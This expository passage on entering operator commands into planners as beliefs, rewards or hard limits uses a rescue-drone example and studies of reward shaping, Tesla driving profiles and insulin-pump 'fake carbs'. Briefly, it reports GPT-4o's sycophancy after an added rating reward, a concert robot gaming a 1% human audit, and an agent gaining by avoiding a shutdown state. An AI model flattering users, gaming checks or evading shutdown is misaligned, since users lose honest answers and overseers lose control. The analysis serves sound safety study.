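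A person can also ask for a route. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentMCTS, an agent for Gnomes at Night, a game in which two players move one token through a maze. The players see different walls, and each can move the token only along the passages in their own maze, so they have to keep handing over control. Before handing over, a player can mark a series of cells for the partner to move the token through next.

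The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations, partly at random, and spends more time on those that have gone well. Its basic reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. If the human has marked m cells, the agent also receives λ^(m−i) for entering the i-th of them, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, so the added reward rises from cell to cell and reaches 1 at the last.

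Suppose the human marks five cells and λ is 0.9. Each step has a penalty of 1 and the bonuses add up to 4.1, so following the whole route gives a net reward of 4.1 − 5 = −0.9, ignoring discounting. A three-step shortcut to the last cell that misses the others collects only the final bonus, for a net reward of 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent takes the longer route. If a single step leads to the last cell, the shortcut's net reward is 0 and the agent takes it instead. No bonus exceeds the penalty for the step into its cell, so the agent can't gain reward by moving back and forth along the route.

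In IntentMCTS, the human's request, a marked route, affects only the agent's rewards. The agent has to guess where the walls in her maze are, and it updates these guesses only from her moves. Chen and colleagues reason that a partner's actions are more reliable than her words when accuracy matters.

Eighteen students each played three games with each of three agents. IntentMCTS's success rate was 18.52 percentage points higher than that of an agent that followed its shortest estimated path, and 5.56 points higher than that of an agent that used the next requested cell only to break ties. With 54 games per agent, those differences are 10 games and 3 games. Chen and colleagues give no significance test, and the three-game difference could easily be due to chance. The students reported less frustration with IntentMCTS, although some were annoyed when it seemed to ignore their route. HARPS users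 had been similarly annoyed when the drone seemed to ignore their reports.

The exact shape of the bonus made little difference. In two-agent simulations, the agents needed 44.2 steps on average with the version described above and between 45.7 and 46.3 with three alternatives. All four versions kept the bonus between 0 and 1.

### Breakpoints in the weights

A bonus can leave the plan exactly as it was. For any policy π, let V₀(π) be the average total of the mission reward, and V₁(π) the average total of whatever the operator has asked for. If the operator's request has a reward weight w, the best achievable value is

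V*(w) = max over π of [ V₀(π) + w V₁(π) ].

For a single policy, the expression in brackets is a straight line in w, with intercept V₀(π) and slope V₁(π). The planner picks the policy whose line is highest at the current w. If there are finitely many policies, the graph of the best value therefore consists of straight segments that meet at corners. Along each segment one policy remains best, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The corners are the breakpoints, where a different policy becomes best. With several weights, planes replace the lines, but the reasoning is the same.

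Suppose the rescue drone gets a bonus w for visiting B. Searching A is worth 48, and searching B is worth 32 + w.

| Bonus for visiting B | Value of searching A | Value of searching B | Best plan | Chance of finding the hiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 32 | A | 48% |
| 10 | 48 | 42 | A | 48% |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | Tie | 48% or 32% |
| 17 | 48 | 49 | B | 32% |
| 50 | 48 | 82 | B | 32% |

The bonus changes nothing up to 16 and switches the plan above it. Going from 17 to 50 again changes nothing.

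Raising a weight never makes a planner that finds the best policy collect less of what the operator asked for. Let π be best at weight w and π′ be best at a higher weight w′. Then

V₀(π) + w V₁(π) ≥ V₀(π′) + w V₁(π′)

V₀(π′) + w′ V₁(π′) ≥ V₀(π) + w′ V₁(π).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (w′ − w)(V₁(π′) − V₁(π)) ≥ 0, so V₁(π′) ≥ V₁(π). If w ≥ 0, the first line then implies that V₀(π′) ≤ V₀(π). The operator gets at least as much of what she asked for, and the written mission reward falls or stays the same. Whether a fall makes the plan worse by the mission objective depends on what the written reward left out.

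Breakpoints make the effect of a click hard to judge. Suppose each click on B adds a bonus of 5. The first three clicks have no visible effect, and the fourth sends the drone to B. An operator who expects a response to every click may decide after two that the interface isn't working, or keep clicking long after the plan has changed. The breakpoint also depends on the drone's belief. If the drone's probability for A were 0.9, diverting it would take a bonus of more than 64; at 0.51, a bonus of more than 1.6 would be enough. To know what her next click will do, the operator would need to see how far away the next breakpoint is.

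The swarm software of Meyer and colleagues avoids such jumps because its robots divide their time between areas in proportion to the shading instead of maximizing a total. A slightly darker area therefore gets slightly more time.

### How large a bonus can be

Ray and colleagues say the reward for finding the target must be higher than any operator reward on the map. Otherwise, they argue, the drone would tend to go to the highly rewarded areas and ignore what it knows about the target's location.

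The rescue drone example shows that the rule isn't enough. Finding the hiker is worth 100, almost six times the bonus of 17 for visiting B, but the drone still flies to B, and its chance of finding the hiker drops from 48% to 32%. The rule fails because the drone is certain to get the bonus if it goes to B, but gets the 100 only if it finds the hiker. Going to B lowers the chance of a find by 0.16, which reduces the expected reward from finding the hiker by 16, so any bonus above 16 is enough to send the drone there.

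The same calculation limits how much bonuses can lower the chance of finding the target. If a find is worth R, no plan can collect more than β in bonuses, and the operator's map has no penalties, the chance falls by at most β ÷ R. A planner that gave up more than that would lose more expected reward from finds than it could gain in bonuses. With β at 17 and R at 100, the limit is 17 percentage points, and the actual loss is 16. Keeping the bonuses available to any one plan below 2% of the reward for a find therefore limits the loss to less than 2 points.

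β has to include everything the drone can collect on one flight. In Ray and colleagues' simulations the reward for a find is 1,000, and a cell with an operator reward of 10 looks harmless beside it. But a route through 50 such cells collects 500, before discounting. Paying for each cell only once limits the total, though the total can still be large. The bound also leaves out step costs and discounting, which a full calculation has to include.

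The effect of a bonus depends on what triggers it as well as on its size. The operator wanted B because the rescue team can land there, which helps only if the hiker is in B. The software could therefore raise the reward for finding the hiker in B instead of rewarding the visit itself. Searching B would then be worth 0.32 × (100 + x), where x is the increase, and the drone would switch only when x exceeded 50. If the probability of B fell close to 0, no ordinary increase would send the drone there, whereas a bonus for visiting adds the same amount to the value of searching B however unlikely the hiker is to be there.

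A bonus for visiting can also reward behavior the operator never asked for. Suppose the drone can collect the bonus by flying over B on its way to A, without searching B. The flyover uses enough battery to lower its detection probability in A from 0.8 to 0.7, so this plan is worth 42 plus the bonus. It is better than flying straight to A once the bonus exceeds 6, and better than searching B whatever the size of the bonus.

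### Rewards that add up

Suppose the drone has enough battery for two searches and the mission ends when it finds the hiker. Searching both areas finds the hiker with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, in either order. If the software gives the bonus for B only once, even a very large bonus just makes the drone search B first. The hiker may have to wait longer, but the drone still has the same chance of finding him.

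If the software gives the bonus on every visit, the drone might search B twice. Two searches of B find the hiker with probability 0.384. The drone gets the first bonus for certain and the second only if the first search fails, which happens with probability 0.68. The plan therefore has an expected reward of 38.4 + 1.68w, compared with 80 + w for searching B and then A. The two are equal when w is about 61.2. Above that, the drone searches B again after an empty search and leaves A unsearched, even though the probability that the hiker is in B has fallen to 0.12.

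On a longer mission, much smaller rewards can do this. If a drone can enter a cell on every second step and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3 times the reward for one visit. A reward of 10 per visit is then worth 103 in total, more than finding the hiker immediately. Ray and colleagues' record of visited cells prevents this kind of loop.

Clicks can also accumulate when several people give commands. If two operators, unaware of each other, each add 10 to B, the total of 20 diverts the drone, although neither click would have done so alone. To avoid this, the software can store each priority with its author and reason. It should add two priorities for the same place only if they have separate reasons, and otherwise replace the first with the second.

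### Bonuses that leave the best plan unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of bonus that can't change which plan is best. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent towards good behaviour, and they traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each step from s to s′, the software adds

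F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns something, and leaving it again costs something.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over any number of steps T, each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term with the last potential shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

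Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but the proof rules out a policy raising its total by looping, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, such as setting the potential to 0 in every final state. Suppose the drone's potential is 17 in B and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The drone gains 17 when it enters B and loses 17 when the mission ends, so B is still worth 32 and the drone searches A. If the mission instead stops at a time limit while the drone is in B, the drone keeps the 17, so it goes to B rather than A. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the more general point that with a finite time limit, the total shaping reward depends on the last state reached, and so on the policy.

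*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any added reward that lacks the potential form may change the best policy in some task. An operator who wants the drone to go somewhere else therefore can't use a potential, because it would leave the best policy unchanged. The bonus in IntentMCTS lacks the potential form, which is why it can draw the agent onto a longer route.

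Potentials are useful when the operator wants to help an agent find the best plan sooner. A planner with little computing time examines only some of the possible plans, and an agent that learns by trial and error may take a long time to come across a reward. A hint given this way can help either one, and a wrong hint doesn't change which plan is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews the extensions since 1999. One lets the potential change over time, so an operator could revise a hint mid-task. Another converts rewards into potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus during training instead.

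A wrong hint can still do harm before the agent has found the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the attempt. The potential rises linearly from −1 to 0 as the agent nears the goal. Halfway there, the best step forward earns an extra reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to 0 when the attempt ends. Over a whole attempt, stepping into the lava and reaching the goal earn the same extra reward, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. An agent that has not yet learned about the goal could therefore learn to prefer the lava for a while.

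### Driving profiles

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, lets drivers choose between profiles. In the test version of 2021 and early 2022, these were Chill, Average and Assertive. The Assertive profile followed the car ahead more closely and changed lanes more often to gain speed. To the driver, choosing a profile is much like changing the weights on time, comfort and caution, whatever the software does internally.

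The choice could also affect whether the car stopped at a stop sign. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in the United States because the software could drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's recall report, number 22V-037, this could happen only if the driver's profile settings allowed it, the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and the roads leading to it had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and removed it with a software update.

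The conditions show that the designers had thought about collisions. But the law requires a full stop whether or not anyone is near, so a driver's preference for a quicker journey should never have been weighed against that requirement. As with the drone's bonus, a setting that changes nothing at most junctions can change the plan where the alternatives are close in value, as they are at an empty junction.

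Tesla kept the profiles and later added more extreme ones. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. Later that month, Reuters reported that the agency had asked Tesla about a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. Neither the investigation nor the question to Tesla was a finding that a profile had caused a violation.

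### An added reward in the training of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which altered the model's behaviour for all its users. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several weighted reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores change the model itself, whereas the scores of a drone's plans affect one flight.

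OpenAI released an update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

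An added signal can have this effect even if the weights on the old signals stay the same. Suppose the old signals score a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer half a point higher. The frank answer has the higher total until the weight on the ratings reaches 2. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the old signals still score the frank answer 1 point higher. Training changes a model gradually, so its answers may change less abruptly than a drone's destination.

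OpenAI gave this explanation without publishing the weights or an experiment that removed only the new signal. Its tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. To undo the change, OpenAI had to restore an earlier version of the model, because resetting a reward weight doesn't change a model that has already finished training.

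## Choosing between a belief, a reward and a hard limit

An operator can send the rescue drone to area B by raising the probability it assigns to B or by adding a bonus for going there. The choice matters once the drone picks up evidence on the way.

### A footprint on the way to B

Suppose one drone receives the walker's report as a change of belief, which puts B at 0.67 and A at 0.33. A second drone instead receives a bonus of 60 for visiting B, so its probabilities stay at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both fly towards B. On the way, each photographs a fresh footprint that is four times as likely if the hiker is in A as if the hiker is in B.

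The first drone's probability for A rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Searching A is now worth 53.3 and searching B 26.7, so the drone turns back. The second drone's probability for A rises from 0.6 to 0.86, which is higher than the first drone's. But searching B is worth 71.4 (11.4 plus the bonus of 60) and searching A only 68.6, so the second drone flies on to B.

The right drone behaviour depends on why the operator favoured B. If she had only the walker's sighting to go on, the correct probability for A is now 0.67, and the second drone has a 27% chance of finding the hiker instead of the 53% it could have had. With a bonus this large, that drone turns back only if its probability for A exceeds 0.875.

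The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose a rescue team in B needs the drone to drop a radio there, regardless of where the hiker is, and the operator sends it by entering a sighting that nobody made. The footprint then makes the drone turn back with the radio still on board. Until then, anyone else who plans a search from the map sees a false probability of 0.67 for B.

A single decision depends only on the product of probability and reward, so tripling the odds of B has the same effect as tripling every reward the drone can earn if the hiker is in B. If a find in B earns 300 instead of 100, searching A is worth 48 and searching B is worth 96, the same ratio as after the walker's report.

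This reward change also gives the same answer after the footprint. With the probability of A at 0.86, searching A is worth 68.6 and searching B 34.3, so the drone turns back. The footprint multiplies the odds on A by four whether the earlier factor of three is in the probabilities or in the rewards. The bonus of 60 works differently because the drone collects it for being in B, with or without the hiker. A reward change can therefore replace a report as evidence comes in only if it scales everything the drone can gain or lose in the state the report favours, including battery costs. Operators who say "favour B" rarely intend to scale all of those rewards and costs.

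### Acting as if something could not happen

A designer can also scale the rewards in some state by zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show that this makes an agent act as if it disbelieved an event while its beliefs stay as they were. They call the result effective disbelief. To get it for an event Z, the designer gives the agent a fixed reward c whenever Z happens and the ordinary reward R otherwise. The expected reward is then

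P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[ R, given that Z does not happen ].

If the agent can't influence whether Z happens, only the last factor depends on its actions. An agent certain that Z was impossible would maximise the same factor, so the two agents behave alike. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a bet on a coin. An agent whose reward on heads is the same whatever it bets loses nothing by betting on tails, so it accepts any odds, even though the probability of heads in its model is still one half.

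This could be useful in the search for the hiker. Suppose a team on foot is searching A and will find him if he is there, so the drone can help only if he is in B. The operator fixes the reward at c for every outcome in which the hiker is in A. Searching A is then worth 0.6c and searching B is worth 0.6c + 32, so the drone goes to B whatever c is. The footprint raises the drone's probability that the hiker is in A to 0.86, but searching B is still better by 11.4.

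If bad weather then forces the team to turn back, the operator restores the original rewards and the drone heads for A at once, because it has kept updating its probabilities. If she had instead set the probability of A to zero, the drone would have flown the same route up to that point, but it would have lost the footprint and every later clue pointing to A, and would have had nothing useful to pass on to the team.

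The method fails if the agent can influence the event. Suppose the drone has a loudspeaker and can call the hiker from one area to the other. If c is 100, the drone gets more reward when the hiker is in A, so it gains by calling him there. If c is 0, it gains by calling him to B.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same problem with a robot at a concert. Its job is to give wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and later to serve drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of guests look like they belong to their true age group. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for a guest's ID. A human checks a random 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 point for each wrong wristband decision the human catches. It gains 1 point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. The robot can expect about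 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives everyone a wristband.

Effective disbelief fixes this, because the robot can't influence which guests the human checks. The designer sets all rewards to zero for guests the human doesn't check. The robot then acts as if the human would check every guest, though the rate in its model is still 1%, and gives wristbands only to guests who are probably adults. Another method makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID, which the robot can't change by what it does at the door.

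A third method deals with rewards that change during a task. When the new reward function takes over, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to the reward it could still have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one. Suppose the operator switches a drone from searching to mapping a fire, when it could still expect a reward of 48 from searching and expects 90 from mapping. The correction is 48 − 90 = −42, so the drone neither gains nor loses from the switch and has no incentive to hurry or prevent it. After the switch, the correction no longer affects the drone's choices, and it maximises the mapping reward.

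Small changes to such a correction can undo it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version for switching an agent off, which gives the agent the reward it would have expected on reaching the state where a person can press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding that state, so the paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove their results for an agent that knows how its world works. If the agent's model is faulty, the designer has to compute the corrections in that faulty model.

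### Limits that no reward can outweigh

Some commands should hold no matter what the drone learns or what it could gain by breaking them. Suppose A lies in an airport's airspace, and the software enters "keep out of A" as a penalty of 20. Searching A is worth 48 − 20 = 28 and searching B is worth 32, so the drone goes to B and the penalty seems to work. After the drone finds the footprint, searching A is worth 68.6 − 20 = 48.6 and searching B is worth 11.4, so the drone flies into the airspace.

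A penalty above 80 would prevent this, since no search is worth more than 80. In a larger problem, the designer may not know the largest possible gain, and the planner can still accept a small risk even when the penalty is large. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance of straying into the airspace lowers a route's expected reward by only 10 points. A hard limit removes the plan from consideration. But if the drone is never certain of its position, a limit that allows no chance of straying could rule out every flight near the airport, so the designer has to set the maximum probability that the limit allows.

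Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, built a robot controller that combines a hard limit with an adjustable preference. The operator writes a hard task and a soft task in linear temporal logic, the notation for conditions on a whole course of events. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest value of

travel cost + β × (how far the plan violates the soft task),

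and it gives any plan that breaks the hard task an infinite cost. The operator can also steer the robot at any moment. The robot's velocity is

u = uᵣ + κ uₕ,

where uᵣ comes from its own controller and uₕ from the operator's joystick. The factor κ is close to 1 in open space and falls to 0 at the edge of any region that would make the hard task impossible to complete.

In a simulated office, the hard task was to carry objects between certain rooms and never enter a room labelled r5. The soft task was to avoid one corridor. With β set at 30, the robot took a long detour. When the operator steered it through the corridor, the software inferred that she minded the corridor less than β implied, lowered β to 16.35 and made a new plan. When she later steered towards r5, κ approached 0, so the joystick had almost no effect and the robot kept to its plan.

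The figure of 16.35 is approximate. A plan stays best for every weight between two breakpoints, so a route can only be used to narrow β to a range. When Guo and colleagues tested the method with a true β of 15, they got 13.4 in a small problem and 16.5 in a larger one.

The proof that the robot always satisfies the hard task holds for every joystick movement, but it assumes that the robot's map is right. If the map shows r5 in the wrong place, the robot will avoid the wrong room. The guarantee also depends on how the controller works, so a limit given to a language model in words has no comparable guarantee.

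### What hard limits cost

A hard limit can leave the planner with no plan. Suppose one operator forbids searching A because of the airport, and another, who hasn't heard about this, forbids searching B because a helicopter is landing there. Each command is sensible, but together they rule out both searches. If the commands were penalties, the planner would break the one with the smaller penalty without reporting the conflict. With hard limits, it has to report that no search is possible, so the operators at least learn of the conflict. In the meantime, the drone still needs an action that is always allowed, such as flying home.

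Guo and colleagues allowed soft tasks because their robot only partly knows its surroundings, and a blocked corridor can make some of its task impossible. Kim, Banks and Shah, in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, went further and made all user advice soft, since a poor strategy entered as a hard constraint could make the problem unsolvable. Their 36 participants each worked on two benchmark problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about pointing satellites. The researchers turned strategies such as "planes should visit each city at most once" into preferences and set the penalty for breaking them at 20% of the estimated cost of the plan.

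They report that the strategies made plans 12.6% better on average. This matches the average over the four conditions with a significant improvement, all of which involved overlapping actions or quantities such as fuel. Plans in the two simplest conditions changed by +1.7% and −2.5%, and the average over all six conditions is 8.2%.

Singh and colleagues also entered people's instructions as preferences, so the planner in their experiment could break any instruction if the rest of the plan gained enough. This fits badly with their paper's opening example, in which the operator has to keep drones out of no-fly zones while they search for missing hikers near a small airport. It also differs from their formal definition, which requires a valid plan to satisfy the operator's condition. The improvement of about 10% in their drone plans is therefore evidence for entering advice as soft preferences,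 but it can't show how well people would write hard limits.

Extra conditions can also slow the planner down. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the average planning time rose from 0.57 seconds to 55.2. Most of the increase came from the headwind task, which averaged 318 seconds, a delay they attribute to the particular planner. In the other five tasks the average rose from about 0.6 seconds to 2.7. They attribute the general increase to the soft constraints, because a planner can't discard a plan for breaking a preference and has to work out whether breaking it is worthwhile.

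A hard limit lets the planner drop a plan as soon as it breaks the limit, which can save time. "Never enter A" removes some of the drone's options. A condition on the order of events takes more computation, because the planner must track how much of it the drone has met. For "visit the ridge before the valley", the state must record whether the drone has been to the ridge, which can double the number of states. Ten independent conditions of this kind could multiply it by 1,024. Neither study timed the same commands in both forms, so we don't know how much time hard limits would have saved or added.

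### Carbohydrates that nobody ate

Operators don't always have the control they need. One participant in the HARPS study entered a false report to get the drone away from a town, and some people with type 1 diabetes similarly enter false information into their insulin pumps.

An automated insulin pump reads the wearer's glucose from a sensor and adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes. Before a meal, the wearer enters the grams of carbohydrate she is about to eat, and the pump delivers a larger dose called a bolus. The entry is a factual report that glucose will soon reach her blood. But sometimes she just wants more insulin. Illness, a high-fat meal, puberty or the days before a period can raise her need for it, and *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that built-in caps often stop the software from delivering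 enough.

Some users of insulin-dosing software enter "fake carbs", meaning carbohydrates they haven't eaten. The interview study *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a woman who had already tried changing her settings and now adds a few fake carbs to make the software react more aggressively.

The design of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can tempt users to overstate their carbohydrates. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, users can't change the insulin sensitivity setting in automated mode. They can request a correction by entering a bolus with zero carbohydrates, but the pump determines whether extra insulin is appropriate. It may also reduce a meal dose when it predicts low glucose, which the trial protocol *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)* calls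 the "safe meal bolus". Entering a larger carbohydrate figure gets around some of these limits, although the manufacturer advises against it.

Suppose a pump delivers 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and a user who wants 3 more units enters 30 grams she won't eat. As with the drones, the false entry leads to the same first action as a true one, but the consequences differ because there is no glucose from food to offset the insulin. Software that tracks undigested carbohydrates will keep predicting a rise in glucose that doesn't happen. The 780G also bases its estimate of insulin sensitivity on the insulin it delivers each day, so the extra units can affect its later doses.

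Some doctors recommend entering more carbohydrates than are eaten during pregnancy, when glucose targets are stricter. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that participants in the CRISTAL trial were advised to do this. With the pump, they spent more of the night in the target range and had less low blood glucose, but the trial missed its main goal of improving time in range over the whole day. Because the trial compared the pump with ordinary care, it can't isolate the effect of the false entries. An Italian position statement, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, suggests adding 10–70% to the carbohydrates at a meal to offset the 780G's bolus reduction. For Control-IQ, a different system, it advises against relying on fake carbohydrates, especially in sleep mode.

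It is hard to establish how many people do this. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests that tricking the system may be more common than anyone realises, because many users hesitate to tell their doctors. Researchers in Athens are running what they call the first structured evaluation of the practice, which was still recruiting in May 2026, according to TrialX's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System*. They plan to enrol 40 children and adolescents who habitually enter fake carbohydrates, and to compare two weeks with the habit to two weeks without it. The main measure is time in the target range, and the researchers will also record low glucose. But they exclude anyone with a recent severe low, which could leave out the children whom the habit has harmed most.

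The closest experimental evidence on low glucose comes from honest mistakes about meal size. In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, a randomised trial, overestimating a 45-gram meal raised the bolus from 4.8 units to 8.4. The system then cut its background insulin from 5.7 units to 4.3. That difference could be due to chance, and it would offset well under half of the excess bolus. In the trial's computer simulations, overestimates didn't increase the time spent with low glucose, and average glucose improved.

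That system, however, could also release glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. An insulin-only pump can only reduce or stop delivery, and it can't remove insulin it has already injected. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that closed-loop systems can't make up for an excessive bolus after someone overestimates a meal. Lows after fake entries are therefore plausible, but how often they happen is still unknown.

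Giving users a direct control is better than asking them to stop reporting meals they haven't eaten. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes two optional functions in the CamAPS HX system, "Boost" and "Ease Off", which raise and lower the intensity of insulin delivery. A user who needs more insulin can press Boost instead of reporting a false meal.

### Facts, priorities and prohibitions

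Asking what should make the operator withdraw a command helps decide how to enter it. If evidence should overturn the command, it states a fact and belongs in the belief. If a good enough alternative should outweigh it, it expresses a priority and belongs in the reward function. If it should stand until someone with the authority lifts it, it is a prohibition, and the software should enter it as a hard limit.

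"Avoid the north-west" could express a belief, a reward or a hard limit. The table shows what the drone does under each reading if area A covers the north-west and the drone starts from its original probabilities. Under the first reading, the drone assumes that a ground team would have found the hiker in A with probability 0.8 if he were there, and that the team didn't leave the footprint.

| What the operator means | How the software enters it | Search before the footprint | Search after the footprint | Flying across A to somewhere else |
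|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ground team has searched there and found nothing." | Belief: A falls from 0.60 to 0.23 | B | A | Crosses freely |
| "People there have complained about the noise." | Reward: a penalty of 20 for flying over A | B | A | Takes a detour if it costs less than 20 |
| "That's the airport's airspace." | Hard limit on entering A | B | B | Always takes a detour |

The drone's first flight is the same in every row. The footprint distinguishes the hard limit from the belief change and the penalty, and a flight across A distinguishes those two from each other.

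Some commands combine a fact with a prohibition. If the operator means that a helicopter is working over the north-west, the software should enter the helicopter's position as a belief and rely on a standing hard limit, "keep clear of aircraft", to keep the drone away. The drone can use the area again once the helicopter has left, whereas a ban on the north-west would still be in force.

When the operator gives no reason, the software should ask for one. If the reason could be safety, it makes sense to treat the command as a hard limit until she replies. Before the footprint turns up, staying out of A lowers the chance of finding the hiker from 48% to 32%. Afterwards, it lowers the chance from 69% to 11%. So if she still hasn't answered when the footprint turns up, the software should ask again and tell her about it.

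## Testing whether a command has distorted the objective

When a bonus turns the rescue drone towards area B, the operator can see that her command worked, but not whether it helped the search. To find out, she has to compare the drone's plan with the one it would have made without the command, and judge both by how likely they are to find the hiker.

### Distortion as a loss

The distortion D of a command is the mission value that it costs:

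D = V₀(π₀; b\*) − V₀(π_c; b\*).

π₀ is the plan the planner makes without the command, and π_c is the plan it makes with the command. V₀ is the average total mission reward, excluding any bonus the command added. The belief b\* combines everything that anyone on the mission knows, including what the operator hasn't told the drone. The formula scores both plans with b\*, even if the planner made them with a less informed belief. A positive D means the command distorted the objective, and a negative D means it improved the plan.

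Suppose the operator adds a bonus of 20 for visiting B, which makes the drone switch from A to B. If she knew nothing that the drone didn't, b\* assigns A a probability of 0.6, and D is 48 − 32 = 16. Her command has cut the chance of finding the hiker from 0.48 to 0.32. But if she had just heard from the walker and added the bonus as the quickest way to act on the call, b\* assigns A a probability of 0.33. The plans to visit A and B are then worth 26.7 and 53.3, so D is −26.7, and the command has raised the chance of finding the hiker from 0.27 to 0.53.

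The drone's log looks the same in both cases. Software that scored the plans with the drone's own belief would report a loss of 16 each time, so the operator must tell it what she knows before it can test whether her command distorted the objective.

The result of the flight doesn't settle the matter either. An operator who sends the drone to B with no new information will still find the hiker 32% of the time, and her command was a mistake even then.

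D compares a command with no command, which is a lower standard than the best possible plan. In the missile task of Singh and colleagues' drone experiment, participants' instructions had a D of −5.7, but the plans they drew by hand were 3.1 points better still.

### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Plan twice from the same situation, with the command and without it.
2. Score both plans by the mission objective, on the best information available.
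3. Vary the size of the change and note where the plan switches.
4. Feed in evidence against the command and see whether the plan responds.
5. Remove the command and check that the earlier behaviour returns.

The scoring must leave out the bonus. The planner picked π_c because it had the highest value under the working objective, which includes the bonus, so π₀ can't beat it on that measure and scoring with the bonus would never reveal a loss. With a bonus of 20 for searching B, searching B scores 52 and searching A scores 48, an apparent gain of 4. Without the bonus, searching B scores 32, so the mission has lost 16.

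If the planner is too complex for an exact calculation, the tester has to simulate flights and count finds. With 100 flights for each plan, the estimated difference in find rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a true difference of 16 points could easily look like 5 or 25. With 1,000 flights for each plan, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

The tester can find where the best plan changes by comparing the straight lines that show how each plan's value depends on the bonus. This is more reliable than varying the bonus in fixed steps, which could miss a plan that is best only over a short range. She plans at bonuses of 0 and 50 and gets "search A" (worth 48) and "search B" (worth 32 plus the bonus). These are equal at 16, so she plans again at exactly 16. If the planner finds nothing worth more than 48 there, 16 is the only breakpoint in the range. But if the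 drone can also collect the bonus by flying over B on its way to A, the planner will return that plan, and comparing it with the direct flight to A gives the true breakpoint, 6. Above 6 the drone still searches A, so an operator who watches only its destination will see nothing wrong, but the chance of a find has dropped from 0.48 to 0.42.

How close the chosen bonus is to a breakpoint also matters. In the version without the flyover, a bonus of 17 sends the drone to B if the probability of A is 0.60 and to A if it is 0.61, but nobody can estimate a lost hiker's location that accurately.

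For the fourth step, the tester can use the footprint. With the footprint and no witness report, searching A is worth 68.6 and searching B is worth 11.4, so any bonus above 57.1 still sends the drone to B and loses 57.1 points of mission value. The table gives D for a bonus of 60.

| What the operator knew | D before the footprint | D after the footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16 | 57.1 |
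| The walker's report | −26.7 | 26.7 |

The operator who had heard from the walker gave a helpful command, and it became a harmful one when the footprint turned up.

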